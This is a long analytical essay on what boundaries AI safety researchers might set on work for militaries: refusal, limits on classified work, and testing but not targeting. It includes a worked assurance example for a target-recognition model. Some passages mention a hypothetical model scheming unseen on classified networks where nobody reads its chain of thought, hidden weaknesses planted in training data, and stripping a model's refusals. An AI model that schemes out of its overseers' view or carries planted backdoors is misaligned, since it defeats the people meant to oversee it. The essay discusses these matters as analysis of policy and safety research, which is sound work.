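# Proposed boundaries for AI safety researchers' work with militaries

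## The question, and the kinds of line that can be drawn

AI safety researchers work to make AI systems reliable, controllable and aligned with what their developers or users intend. They work in universities, independent institutes, government and the companies that build large AI models. Armed forces now ask for their help, and the researchers disagree about how much to give. Some refuse outright, while others accept with conditions, such as testing a military system but not helping it find targets, or advising a defence ministry but building nothing for it. Such a condition is a line, or boundary, meaning a rule stated in advance about which military work a researcher or organisation will not do or support.

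### Why armed forces want safety researchers

Commanders need to know how the systems they rely on will behave, which is hard with modern AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Engineers call a model brittle when its performance drops quickly outside the conditions it was trained in, sometimes because of differences a person would think irrelevant. Nobody can fully understand how such a model reaches its answers, so operators may miss its errors, and its performance can also drift after it enters service. Safety researchers look for such faults as part of their job. The paper, which has a co-author at the US Army War College, adds that militaries around the world worry about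 their own lack of AI expertise.

The US government has asked for AI safety researchers' skills in nearly the same terms the researchers use. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the national security agencies to ensure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust one keeps performing when circumstances vary, even beyond what its designers had in mind. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it. The president also told agencies to prioritise research on all four properties and to start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts the government can call on.

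In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told its staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". (The administration has used that name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) had already warned of a race to the bottom in how the United States evaluates large AI models for national security. A safety researcher who works for the Pentagon may therefore be there to find out whether a system is fit for use, or to help an organisation that has already decided to use it.

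Armed forces have another reason to seek out AI safety researchers, because soldiers and civilians increasingly use the same models. In July 2025, the Pentagon brought in Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which all make chatbots for the general public (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Its January strategy calls for the newest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and for some three million military and civilian staff to have access to leading models. Someone who makes a commercial chatbot more dependable may therefore make a military tool more dependable without working with a military.

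### The stages of military AI work

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons and covers design, development, acquisition, testing, fielding and employment. For safety researchers, a slightly simpler sequence is enough: basic research, development, testing, deployment and operation.

Basic research produces methods that aren't designed for a particular customer, such as ways to train a model to follow instructions or to measure the uncertainty in its answers. Safety researchers often publish this work, so anyone can use it. Many military systems use civilian models and tools, and according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the researchers who developed them often don't know about the military use.

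In development, a team builds or adapts a particular system. Safety skills help determine which requests a model refuses and how closely it follows instructions. The same skills can be used to remove refusals. Using records that the news site The Intercept had sued to obtain, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

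Testing seems to be the stage that best fits safety researchers' usual work. They attack a model on purpose to expose its weaknesses (red-teaming), try it in unfamiliar conditions, and produce assurance, or evidence that a system is safe and reliable enough for a stated use. Testers must be free to conclude that the system falls short. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* examines whether military AI could ever be safe, and under what conditions.

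At deployment, the system goes to its users with whatever safety stack the supplier keeps around it (refusals, filters, monitoring and shut-off tools). In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promised "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop", meaning researchers with security clearances.

Operation is the system's use in real missions. At this stage, researchers can watch for drift, investigate failures and compare what the system did with what its operators wanted. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls for systematic analysis of this kind after missions. A researcher who does it may learn what the system helped to strike, which a researcher who developed a basic method will probably never know.

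### The terms in dispute

Targeting means finding, identifying, ranking and choosing what or whom to attack, and directing force against it. An analyst does targeting when they pick one truck out of a convoy on drone video and pass its position to the artillery, and software that picks out the truck automates part of that work.

A decision-support system analyses information and recommends options, including targets, to a human who decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. According to CSIS, it was built for intelligence and targeting. The Oxford researcher Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that armed forces have already used decision support and automated target generation in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

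Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) complained in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that "human-in-the-loop" once implied hands-on remote control but had come to cover a person who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the machine is doing or why. For the proposed lines, human control means a person's real ability to judge and stop each use of force.

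The Pentagon defines a fully autonomous weapon as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Russian V2U, a drone that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with no operator involved. The idea is older than modern AI, since Israel's Harpy drone could hunt enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. The Pentagon distinguishes these weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and from operator-supervised ones, which act alone while a person watches and can step in.

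These categories are not firm. Anduril's Altius drone can run a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security describes it as a weapon that could be autonomous but that its users have chosen to run semi-autonomously. Even the standard example, the V2U, is contested. CSIS calls it fully autonomous but also says that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons.

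A general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is an AI model that can do many tasks it was not specifically built for. Businesses use Claude to write software, and Rosen cites reports that the Pentagon relied on it extensively in the war with Iran.

An air-gapped network has no connection to the supplier of the software that runs on it. If a copy of a model runs on such a network inside a secure military building, officers can ask it anything, and the company that made it cannot see the questions or answers or switch the model off.

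"All lawful uses" is a contract term that lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, without further limits from the supplier. If a company forbids its customers to profile citizens with data from commercial brokers, but the law allows the military to buy and analyse such data, the term overrides the company's rule. The January strategy gave officials 180 days to put the equivalent phrase, "any lawful use", into every Pentagon contract for AI services. According to Defense One (2026), this means that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general.

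### What a line can divide

The proposed lines cut military work in four different places.

| What the line divides | Examples | What its holder must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| The task a person does | Testing but not targeting; advice but not development | What the researcher's own work consists of |
| The purpose of the system | Defence but not offence; no mass surveillance | How the military will use the system |
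| The weapon or command system it touches | No fully autonomous weapons; nothing in nuclear command | What the model connects to |
| The terms of the work | No classified work; no use that the supplier cannot monitor | What the contract and the network allow |

Mass surveillance here means collecting or analysing data on large numbers of people who are not individually suspected of anything. Nuclear command means the people, sensors, networks and procedures that a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and release its own weapons.

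The right-hand column matters because a line about purpose often depends on information that only the military holds. A researcher usually knows whether she spent the week testing software or choosing targets, but she may have no way of knowing how the software was used afterwards. Two other positions don't divide military work in this way. Some people hold that researchers should refuse all of it, and others hold that only the law may limit what armed forces do with AI.

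### Who draws the line

A pledge can bind one person or a whole institution. In 2018 Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, both signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Dean's commitment was personal, and the last resort of someone with a personal line is to resign. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, describes doing that after Google signed its classified contract with the Pentagon. DeepMind's commitment was institutional, so it covered everyone on the staff, but management can reinterpret or drop such a commitment. Google's 2018 AI principles, which listed applications the company would not pursue, were also institutional, and Google removed their bans on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. According to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following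 Google’s Pentagon AI Deal*, DeepMind staff have since asked for both a company commitment against weapons and a right for each employee to abstain from work that violates his or her beliefs.

A supplier's contract term reaches further, because the customer has agreed to it and a court may enforce it. Anthropic's two limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons, were contract terms. A law binds everyone within its scope, including people who never agreed to it, and only a legislature can change a statute. As Rosen points out, Directive 3000.09 is internal Pentagon policy rather than law, and the White House ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update it within 90 days. A pending U.S. Senate bill would put a broader definition of autonomous weapons into statute. It covers systems that can "identify, select, or engage" targets on their own, while the directive covers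 only systems that can both select and engage them.

### Three tests for a line

A line is meaningful if the cases on either side of it differ morally or in risk. One possible line is a ban on using chatbot-style models to steer armed drones. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, OpenAI's Barak (2026) thinks these models are extremely ill-suited to steering drones, because a drone that must survive radio jamming needs a model on board, but accepts that they may eventually help people select targets. If Barak is right, the ban would rule out a use that was already unlikely and still permit the more likely one.

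A line is enforceable if someone can detect a breach and then act on it. A supplier might learn that a customer has crossed a line but lack the legal right to end the contract or the technical means to cut off the model. The White House has ordered agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on.

A line is stable if it survives pressure from a government, a competitor, an employer or a war. A stable line may still move for good reasons, for instance when a technology turns out safer or more dangerous than people expected, but not because keeping it has become difficult. Turner similarly defines a principle as a commitment made in advance so that its holder cannot argue his way out of it later. The contract language he drafted for Google had to exclude targeting without human control while permitting missile defence, provide for audits that respected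 military secrecy, and stand up to people looking for loopholes.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Until 2026 a researcher could treat most of this as hypothetical. Then the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" terms, and in March it declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to give up its two limits. In September, Biddle (2026) published records of how closely the military works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the US military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By early December, officials had deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare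 Command*).

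## Refusing all military work, or all classified work

The broadest boundary is to refuse all work for armed forces. A narrower one is to accept some military work but nothing classified, because a supplier cannot see what secret work is for. Anyone who defends a different boundary, such as helping with testing but not targeting, has to explain why researchers shouldn't adopt one of these two instead.

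### Wiener's refusal

Soon after the Second World War, an engineer working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) refused to send it. He was not a lifelong pacifist, since he had written the paper for a US government defence research committee during the war.

Scholars customarily send their work to anyone who seriously asks for it. Wiener thought this custom was no longer innocent after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He believed that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it, and that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He concluded that a scientist who shares such knowledge takes on "a serious responsibility" for choosing who receives it.

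Part of his case was a forecast that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home, but armies later built guided missiles that shoot down bombers and other missiles. He also admitted that the engineer could get the paper from the government anyway, so he himself could "only protest *pro forma*". *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947), an article for a Trotskyist newspaper, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility".

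Wiener also wrote in the letter that he did not expect to publish any future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". This may have mattered more, because an engineer can find an existing paper in an archive but can't use one that Wiener never wrote, at least until somebody else has the same idea.

### Researchers as implicated subjects

Wiener knew which paper the engineer wanted and why. Most AI researchers have no such direct link to a weapon, but *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) argues that they are still involved. The two researchers, who work at the Mila AI institute in Montreal, borrow the term "implicated subject" from the scholar Michael Rothberg. It means someone who contributes to a harmful system, or benefits from it, without controlling it or directly doing the harm. The term describes a person's position in a system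 without assigning guilt, and the same person can be close to the perpetrators in one system and to the victims in another.

They trace how AI research reaches weapons through money, companies and people. The US Department of Defense has funded AI since the 1960s, and they argue that its interests shaped even how the field defines intelligence. The potential value of its AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to about $4.3 billion in 2023, when it made up some 95 percent of the federal total. Large technology companies contribute around a quarter of the publications at AI conferences, and several also work with armies and arms manufacturers. The chief scientist of Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled attack drones, used to help run Facebook's AI research laboratory, and Helsing's researchers have co-written papers presented at major AI conferences.

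Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia ask colleagues to avoid military funding and collaborations, even for work that the funder calls basic research, and to look for civilian grants or philanthropic money instead. They say researchers who can't avoid military money should examine how their work serves military agendas and consider "possible ways to sabotage them through collective direct action". They also recommend unions, open letters, strikes and whistleblowing. They expect more from tenured professors than from junior researchers, and note that foreign students may face extra risks if they protest.

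This history is good evidence that AI research as a whole contributes to weapons development, but it doesn't show that any particular paper did. The definition of an implicated subject is also so broad that it would cover a taxpayer protected by an army. The argument therefore needs another reason why researchers should refuse this work in particular. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia give one in a closing statement of their own beliefs, where they call killing a human being a profound and unrepairable harm. A reader who thinks some wars of defence are just could agree with the whole history and still take Pentagon funding.

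### Forge's case against weapons research

In *The Morality of Weapons Research* (2019), the Australian philosopher John Forge starts from the premise that weapons are means of harming people, so anyone who designs them needs a justification. The usual justification is that a weapon will defend or deter. Forge replies that a weapon can do either only because it can harm, so harm is its primary purpose, whatever its designers say it is for. He makes no exception for weapons described as defensive. His argument does not depend on a forecast about one weapon or the history of one field.

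Forge adds that a design outlasts the war or the government that prompted it. A researcher who designs a weapon for a just cause cannot know who will build it in thirty years, or whom they will use it against. Mikhail Kalashnikov designed his rifle for the Soviet army, and insurgents and child soldiers have since carried it on several continents. The methods behind an AI system can spread more easily than a rifle.

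However, uncertainty about the future can also count in favour of weapons research, because the same design might one day help a small country resist an invasion. To rule out weapons research, Forge has to hold that the duty not to supply the means of harm outweighs any duty to prevent harm. That is plausible for a private individual, but harder to accept for a state with citizens to protect. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ideally ban weapons that make lethal decisions without direct human involvement. But in their 2024 paper, they consider an aggressor whose autonomous weapons neither conventional forces nor nuclear deterrence could counter, and concede that other countries might then need such weapons too. They call this scenario far from guaranteed, but a rule of universal refusal makes no provision for it.

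Forge's line is also narrower than a refusal of all military work, since it covers only research meant to create or improve weapons. It would seem to bar a safety researcher from making a targeting model more dependable, but not from testing an army's payroll software.

### Refusing classified work

In April 2026, more than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to turn down classified work for the Pentagon, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reports that about two-fifths of the signatories worked in Google's AI division and a similar share in its cloud business.

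The signatories wrote that their "proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its worst uses, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. They were worried about autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and other harms. They argued that in a classified setting such uses could happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", and that the only way to guarantee Google had no part in them was to "reject any classified workloads". One of the organisers, quoted in L'Orient Today, called classified work "by definition opaque" and gave the targeting of innocent civilians as an example of what it might conceal.

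The argument here is that a supplier cannot keep a promise about how customers will use its model if it never learns how they use it, which could be true even if classified work isn't wrong in itself. Google's eventual agreement with the Pentagon made the problem worse. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, the contract states that the AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

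Alex Turner signed the letter although he did not think "no classified contracts" was the right line, only that it was "better than no line at all". His own draft contract relied on a neutral auditor rather than a ban on secret work, which suggests a likely reason. A ban on classified work sorts tasks by secrecy, which is a poor guide to harm. It would stop Google from helping to plan a city's missile defence if the plans were secret, but would not affect the Gemini agents that Google had already supplied to the Pentagon's unclassified networks.

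The ban does have the advantage of simplicity. It depends only on whether a contract covers classified work, so nobody has to argue about what counts as targeting or as appropriate human control.

*Why I left Google DeepMind* also raises a concern from safety research. Developers look for deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Turner expects that by default nobody with the right training would do this on a classified network. A model with aims of its own could then scheme more easily, and it would be close to powerful people and infrastructure. But the same concern can support taking classified work. If the military is going to run the model anyway, someone who can read a chain of thought ought to be there, and a researcher who refuses all classified work cannot be that person.

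### Separation instead of refusal

Universities and companies can also allow military work while keeping it separate from people who don't want to take part. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) recommend that each institution publish rules for protecting civilian AI research, disclose its military funding and affiliations, and keep civilian staff, models, computing infrastructure and money separate from their military counterparts. They also recommend that students and early-career researchers enter classified work only through a clear opt-in. Finally, they suggest review boards for projects with military implications, like those that already review biosafety and research on human subjects.

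These rules are mainly meant to protect academic freedom. When a defence programme absorbs a university laboratory, officials may gain a say in what the laboratory publishes, whom it hires and which foreign colleagues it works with. The 2024 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed that universities oversee military funding as closely as many oversee industry funding, with ethics training and administrative checks. It emphasised that this was "not a call for universities to swear off military funding altogether". According to the paper, defence-funded research with no close connection to combat poses little threat to academic freedom.

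In *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, Cook (2021) wanted something much closer to a boycott. He surveyed five years of papers at two conferences on AI and games and found 28 with military funding or military-affiliated co-authors, 15 of them from the most recent year. He proposed that conferences and journals reject submissions from authors who work for armed forces, intelligence agencies or defence companies, as well as any work with stated military aims. He also wanted authors to disclose indirect military funding and wanted colleagues to help each other find other grants.

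An opt-in is easier to defend than a boycott because it respects researchers on both sides of the argument. But it protects conscience only if researchers can refuse without serious consequences. Cook acknowledges that grants keep people employed and that some of those people need a job to keep a visa. A doctoral student whose supervisor has only defence funding may have very little choice, even with a formal opt-in.

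### If someone else will do the work anyway

Philosophers call one objection to all these forms of refusal the replaceability argument: if one researcher turns down a job, another will take it, so the refusal prevents nothing, and it makes things worse if the replacement is less careful.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him. If George declines, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would pursue the research more zealously. Utilitarians judge acts by their consequences, and Williams thought they would have to say that George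 should obviously take the job. He expected many people to doubt that this could be the right answer.

The argument depends on how likely the post is to be filled if George refuses it. Suppose his rival would do twice as much harm in the job as he would. If the rival is certain to get the job, George's refusal doubles the harm. If there is an even chance that the post stays empty, the expected harm is the same whether he refuses or accepts. If the post is more likely than not to stay empty, refusing leads to less expected harm.

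The record of military AI contracts supports the argument. Palantir took over Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, after Google gave it up. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but its competitors did not. Fortune (2026) listed OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that accepted terms similar to Google's. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the heads of seven companies with new agreements for classified systems, objecting that the terms would permit all lawful uses, including mass surveillance. The replacements were therefore less restrictive than the company that had refused, much as George's colleague would have predicted.

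In his 1948 book *Cybernetics*, Wiener himself acknowledged that suppressing the new technology would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He concluded that scientists should explain to the public where the work was heading and keep their own efforts in fields as far from war as possible.

Williams's reply concerns integrity. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. If George has to take the job whenever a rival would be worse, then other people's plans determine what he does, and his deepest convictions become just one more thing to weigh. This gives George good grounds to refuse. It doesn't show that his friend with different convictions must refuse too, so it can't by itself support a rule for a whole profession. It also does little to help the people whom the rival's weapons might kill.

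Another reply is that the argument treats each refusal in isolation. If enough chemists refuse, the laboratory may not find someone else to hire. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia rely on collective action for this reason. Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway, but thinks Google could perhaps have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic by showing independence earlier. He also explains why large groups of employees tend to split. Management need only offer a few senior members large retention bonuses, perhaps $15 million each. Nobody knows how committed the others are, and nobody expects to change the outcome by quitting alone.

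A refusal can still have effects after the work has gone elsewhere. Turner quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to depend on Google because it had dropped Maven eight years earlier. The employees who opposed Maven had made Google look less dependable as a military supplier, even though they had not stopped the programme.

How much a refusal achieves also depends on how scarce the refuser's skills are. Turner believes that AI companies depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. He guessed that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but that it might give way if Jeff Dean threatened to leave. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that the engineering talent needed for autonomous weapons is not scarce. These claims are compatible because they concern different products. Engineers in many countries can build a drone that finds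 and follows a target using a small model on a modest chip. Only a handful of companies can train a leading general-purpose model, so a refusal by their top researchers would be much harder to work around. An ordinary safety researcher probably has far less leverage than Dean.

Anyone who claims that a replacement would be less careful also assumes that a careful insider can change something. Turner doubts this in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had defended having a seat "at the table", where he could help decide safety questions as they arose. Turner accepts that Hassabis may have averted something worse, but points out that the contract gave the employees who had objected no binding concession.

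George's case also differs from a safety researcher's in how each would do good. George's colleague wants him in the laboratory because he would work with less zeal and so slow the research. A safety researcher who joins a military project would usually hope to do good by working well. Making a weapon more reliable may spare bystanders, but it may also give commanders more reason to use it.

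## Testing and assurance, but not targeting

Some people think safety researchers should help armed forces test and red-team AI systems, study how those systems reach their answers and certify whether they are fit for use, but should not build or tune systems that choose targets. It can be hard to say where targeting begins in decision-support software, but a model that marks vehicles for attack clearly counts.

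### Why testing might save lives

The main argument for this work is that unreliable systems kill the wrong people. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute give two examples from Gaza. Israeli forces used large AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, despite evidence that such models handled Arabic poorly. They also used an algorithm to estimate how many civilians a strike might harm, based on the phones connected to nearby cell towers. It didn't account for phones that were switched off or children who didn't have phones. A tester who asked how the algorithm counted children could have exposed the fault before anyone relied on it.

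Testers can also help to get a bad weapon cancelled, which takes it away from commanders. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York had embarrassingly failed tests, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. Two years later, after more poor results, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the gun, on which the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

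### Assuring a target-recognition model

Suppose an army wants a model that finds mobile rocket launchers in drone video and marks them for an operator, who decides whether to attack.

The tester first writes down the intended use, including which launchers the model must recognise, in what terrain and weather, and from what height, as well as who acts on its marks and how long they have. Someone must also decide in advance how many errors are too many. Khlaaf and West compare this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no general test for "vehicles". Khlaaf and West also distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written safety specification, from validation, which checks that it does its job where people will use it. If the specification omits school buses, the model could pass verification but fail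 validation.

Next, the tester chooses conditions that resemble the intended use. She needs smoke, snow, decoys and half-hidden launchers, as well as buses, cranes and timber lorries that look like launchers from above. The developers must not have trained the model on her test images, or it may have learned the answers. The Pentagon divides this work into developmental testing, which helps engineers find faults while they build, and operational testing, in which typical users try the system under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the first, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the second.

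The tester then measures how often the model misses launchers and how often it marks other vehicles by mistake. Suppose the model finds 95 percent of launchers and wrongly marks 2 percent of other vehicles. On a test set of 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, it makes 475 correct marks and 10 wrong ones, so 98 percent of its marks are right. If the drone then flies over a district with 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are launchers, the model finds 19 launchers and wrongly marks about 20 other vehicles. About half of its marks are now wrong, although its error rates haven't changed.

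Showing that errors are rare takes a lot of data. A tester who wants 95 percent confidence that a model wrongly marks fewer than one vehicle in 1,000 needs about 3,000 independent examples with no mistakes. For one in 10,000, she needs about 30,000. Repeated frames of the same parked bus are not independent examples. Engineers rate safety equipment against similar limits. On a standard four-level scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce, equipment at the lowest level fails 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, while equipment at the highest level fails at most once in 10,000 times.

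Then the tester attacks the model. She might see whether a painted pattern or a sheet of netting hides a launcher, or makes a bus resemble one. She also looks for tampering with the training data. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) warns that a very small number of manipulated files can plant a hidden weakness that shows up only in particular circumstances. (DARPA is the Pentagon's advanced research agency.)

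A safety researcher should test the operators along with the model, because someone who has seen the model get fifty answers right may stop checking the next one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) similarly cautions that a system's technical scores may not match its performance in operations.

Finally, she recommends for or against fielding. She might recommend the model for open desert but not for towns, or only if a second sensor confirms each mark. If the developers later update the model, she has to repeat at least some of the tests, because the version she tested is no longer the one in use. This work is harder with modern AI than with a rifle. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging.

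### AI Forge

In 2026 the US government began recruiting universities for research of this kind through a programme called AI Forge. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation, which funds civilian science, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body for AI testing and standards. They drew up the agenda after a workshop in January with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies.

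The programme has three research areas, each with five problems for universities to work on. Interpretability research studies why a model behaves as it does, so that operators can predict its failures and investigators can trace their causes. Control research looks for ways to keep a system doing what people intend, correct it quickly when it doesn't, and keep human oversight workable as systems become more capable. Research on adversarial robustness aims to keep systems working while an enemy attacks them. Projects run for up to a year, with budgets from $750,000 to $3 million or more.

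DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities for ideas. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, so there were no results to judge yet. By late November, GovSignals listed a second cycle that included a fourth area, assurance. One problem in that area is how to justify continuing to trust a system for a particular mission as conditions change.

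No problem on the June list involves a university building a system that selects targets, so the programme seems to fall within the proposed boundary. But DARPA wants the research because AI is entering "warfighting functions", where it may act too fast for traditional human oversight. DARPA also wants control methods that do not make a system less effective in its mission. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page, the programme's hypothesis is that shared research can speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies.

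Control research is the hardest work to classify under this boundary. It includes measuring whether a system stays within its limits, which is testing, but also inventing the mechanisms that keep it there, which is closer to development. The same mechanisms could restrain an erratic targeting system or make it a weapon that follows commands more reliably.

### How a passed test helps to field a weapon

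The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires testing before fielding. According to the Department of Defense, the directive is meant to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This does not require a person to approve every attack, and the appropriate level may differ between a missile-defence battery with seconds to react and a drone that circles for hours. Testers can measure how often operators notice a wrong identification, or how long they have to cancel an attack, but the directive sets no minimum for either.

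The Pentagon requires testing and review for every weapon. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment, unless a specific exemption applies, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Weapons that attack only what an operator has selected are generally exempt, so the rocket-launcher model would probably not need this extra review. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that officials can also waive some senior reviews and that key terms remain ambiguous.

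A clear procedure can make it easier to field a weapon. When the Pentagon last updated the directive, in January 2023, it added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the update was meant to "give a green light" to commanders and project managers. A tester who reports that a weapon meets its requirements helps it through this process, even if she did not work on its code.

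The rules may soon change. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on June 5, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It was due by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would protect Americans and allies from unintended harm if it revised the policy so quickly, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A Senate bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, making it harder for the Pentagon to drop them on its own.

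A tester also has to decide how much to help developers fix the failures she finds. Suppose the launcher model mistakes buses for launchers at dusk. If she reports only that it failed, the developers might spend months looking for the cause. If she tells them about the dusk images, they will retrain the model on more of them, and her finding will contribute to its development. If she selects the new training images herself, she is tuning a targeting system. She can keep some distance by describing failures without designing the repairs, and by holding back a separate set of images for the next test, though good testing usually still improves the weapon.

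The line between testing and targeting is hard to defend as a way to avoid helping to kill people. A researcher who thinks such help is wrong has reason to refuse testing too, while one who thinks accurate weapons spare bystanders has no obvious reason to stop at testing, since retraining the model might spare more of them.

Independence is a better reason to separate the two jobs. A tester who had tuned the model would be judging her own work, and she might be slow to notice what she had overlooked the first time. But a conflict-of-interest rule covers less than the original line. It would stop her from certifying a targeting model she had built, but not from building another for somebody else to certify.

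The tester can also say in her defence that she helps only the weapons that pass. This distinguishes her from a developer, provided that some weapons fail the tests and that failing has consequences.

### What makes a tester independent

To assess a system honestly, a tester needs access to it and information about how people will use it, but secrecy can prevent her from getting either. The AI Now Institute points out that companies conceal how they developed their models, while armed forces classify how they use them. It adds that only the suppliers knew the details of how some military AI systems had been evaluated, which gave them a conflict of interest.

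A safety researcher who tests a weapon also needs to be able to report her findings to someone outside the programme. Much of the test record has to stay secret, but she can still report to a legislature or to cleared officials who don't depend on the weapon's success. Someone also has to be able to stop the weapon because of her findings. If her contract lets her advise but not publish, and the programme manager can ignore her advice, she has little basis for claiming that her work stops bad systems.

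The Pentagon's operational testing office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has much of this independence. It reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, and by law a major weapon cannot go into full production until the office has reported on it. The office cannot cancel a weapon itself. Its influence depends on having enough staff to find problems and on others acting on its findings.

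In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, less than six months after it issued the manual on operational testing of AI. He wrote in a memo that the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. He predicted the cuts would save more than $300 million a year, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Robert Behler, who ran the office during Trump's first term, said the cuts would prevent it from meeting its obligations to Congress, according to CBS News.

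A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Its land warfare section went from 19 posts to 4, then to 5. Its oversight list shrank from 265 weapon programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, although GAO notes that several factors contributed.

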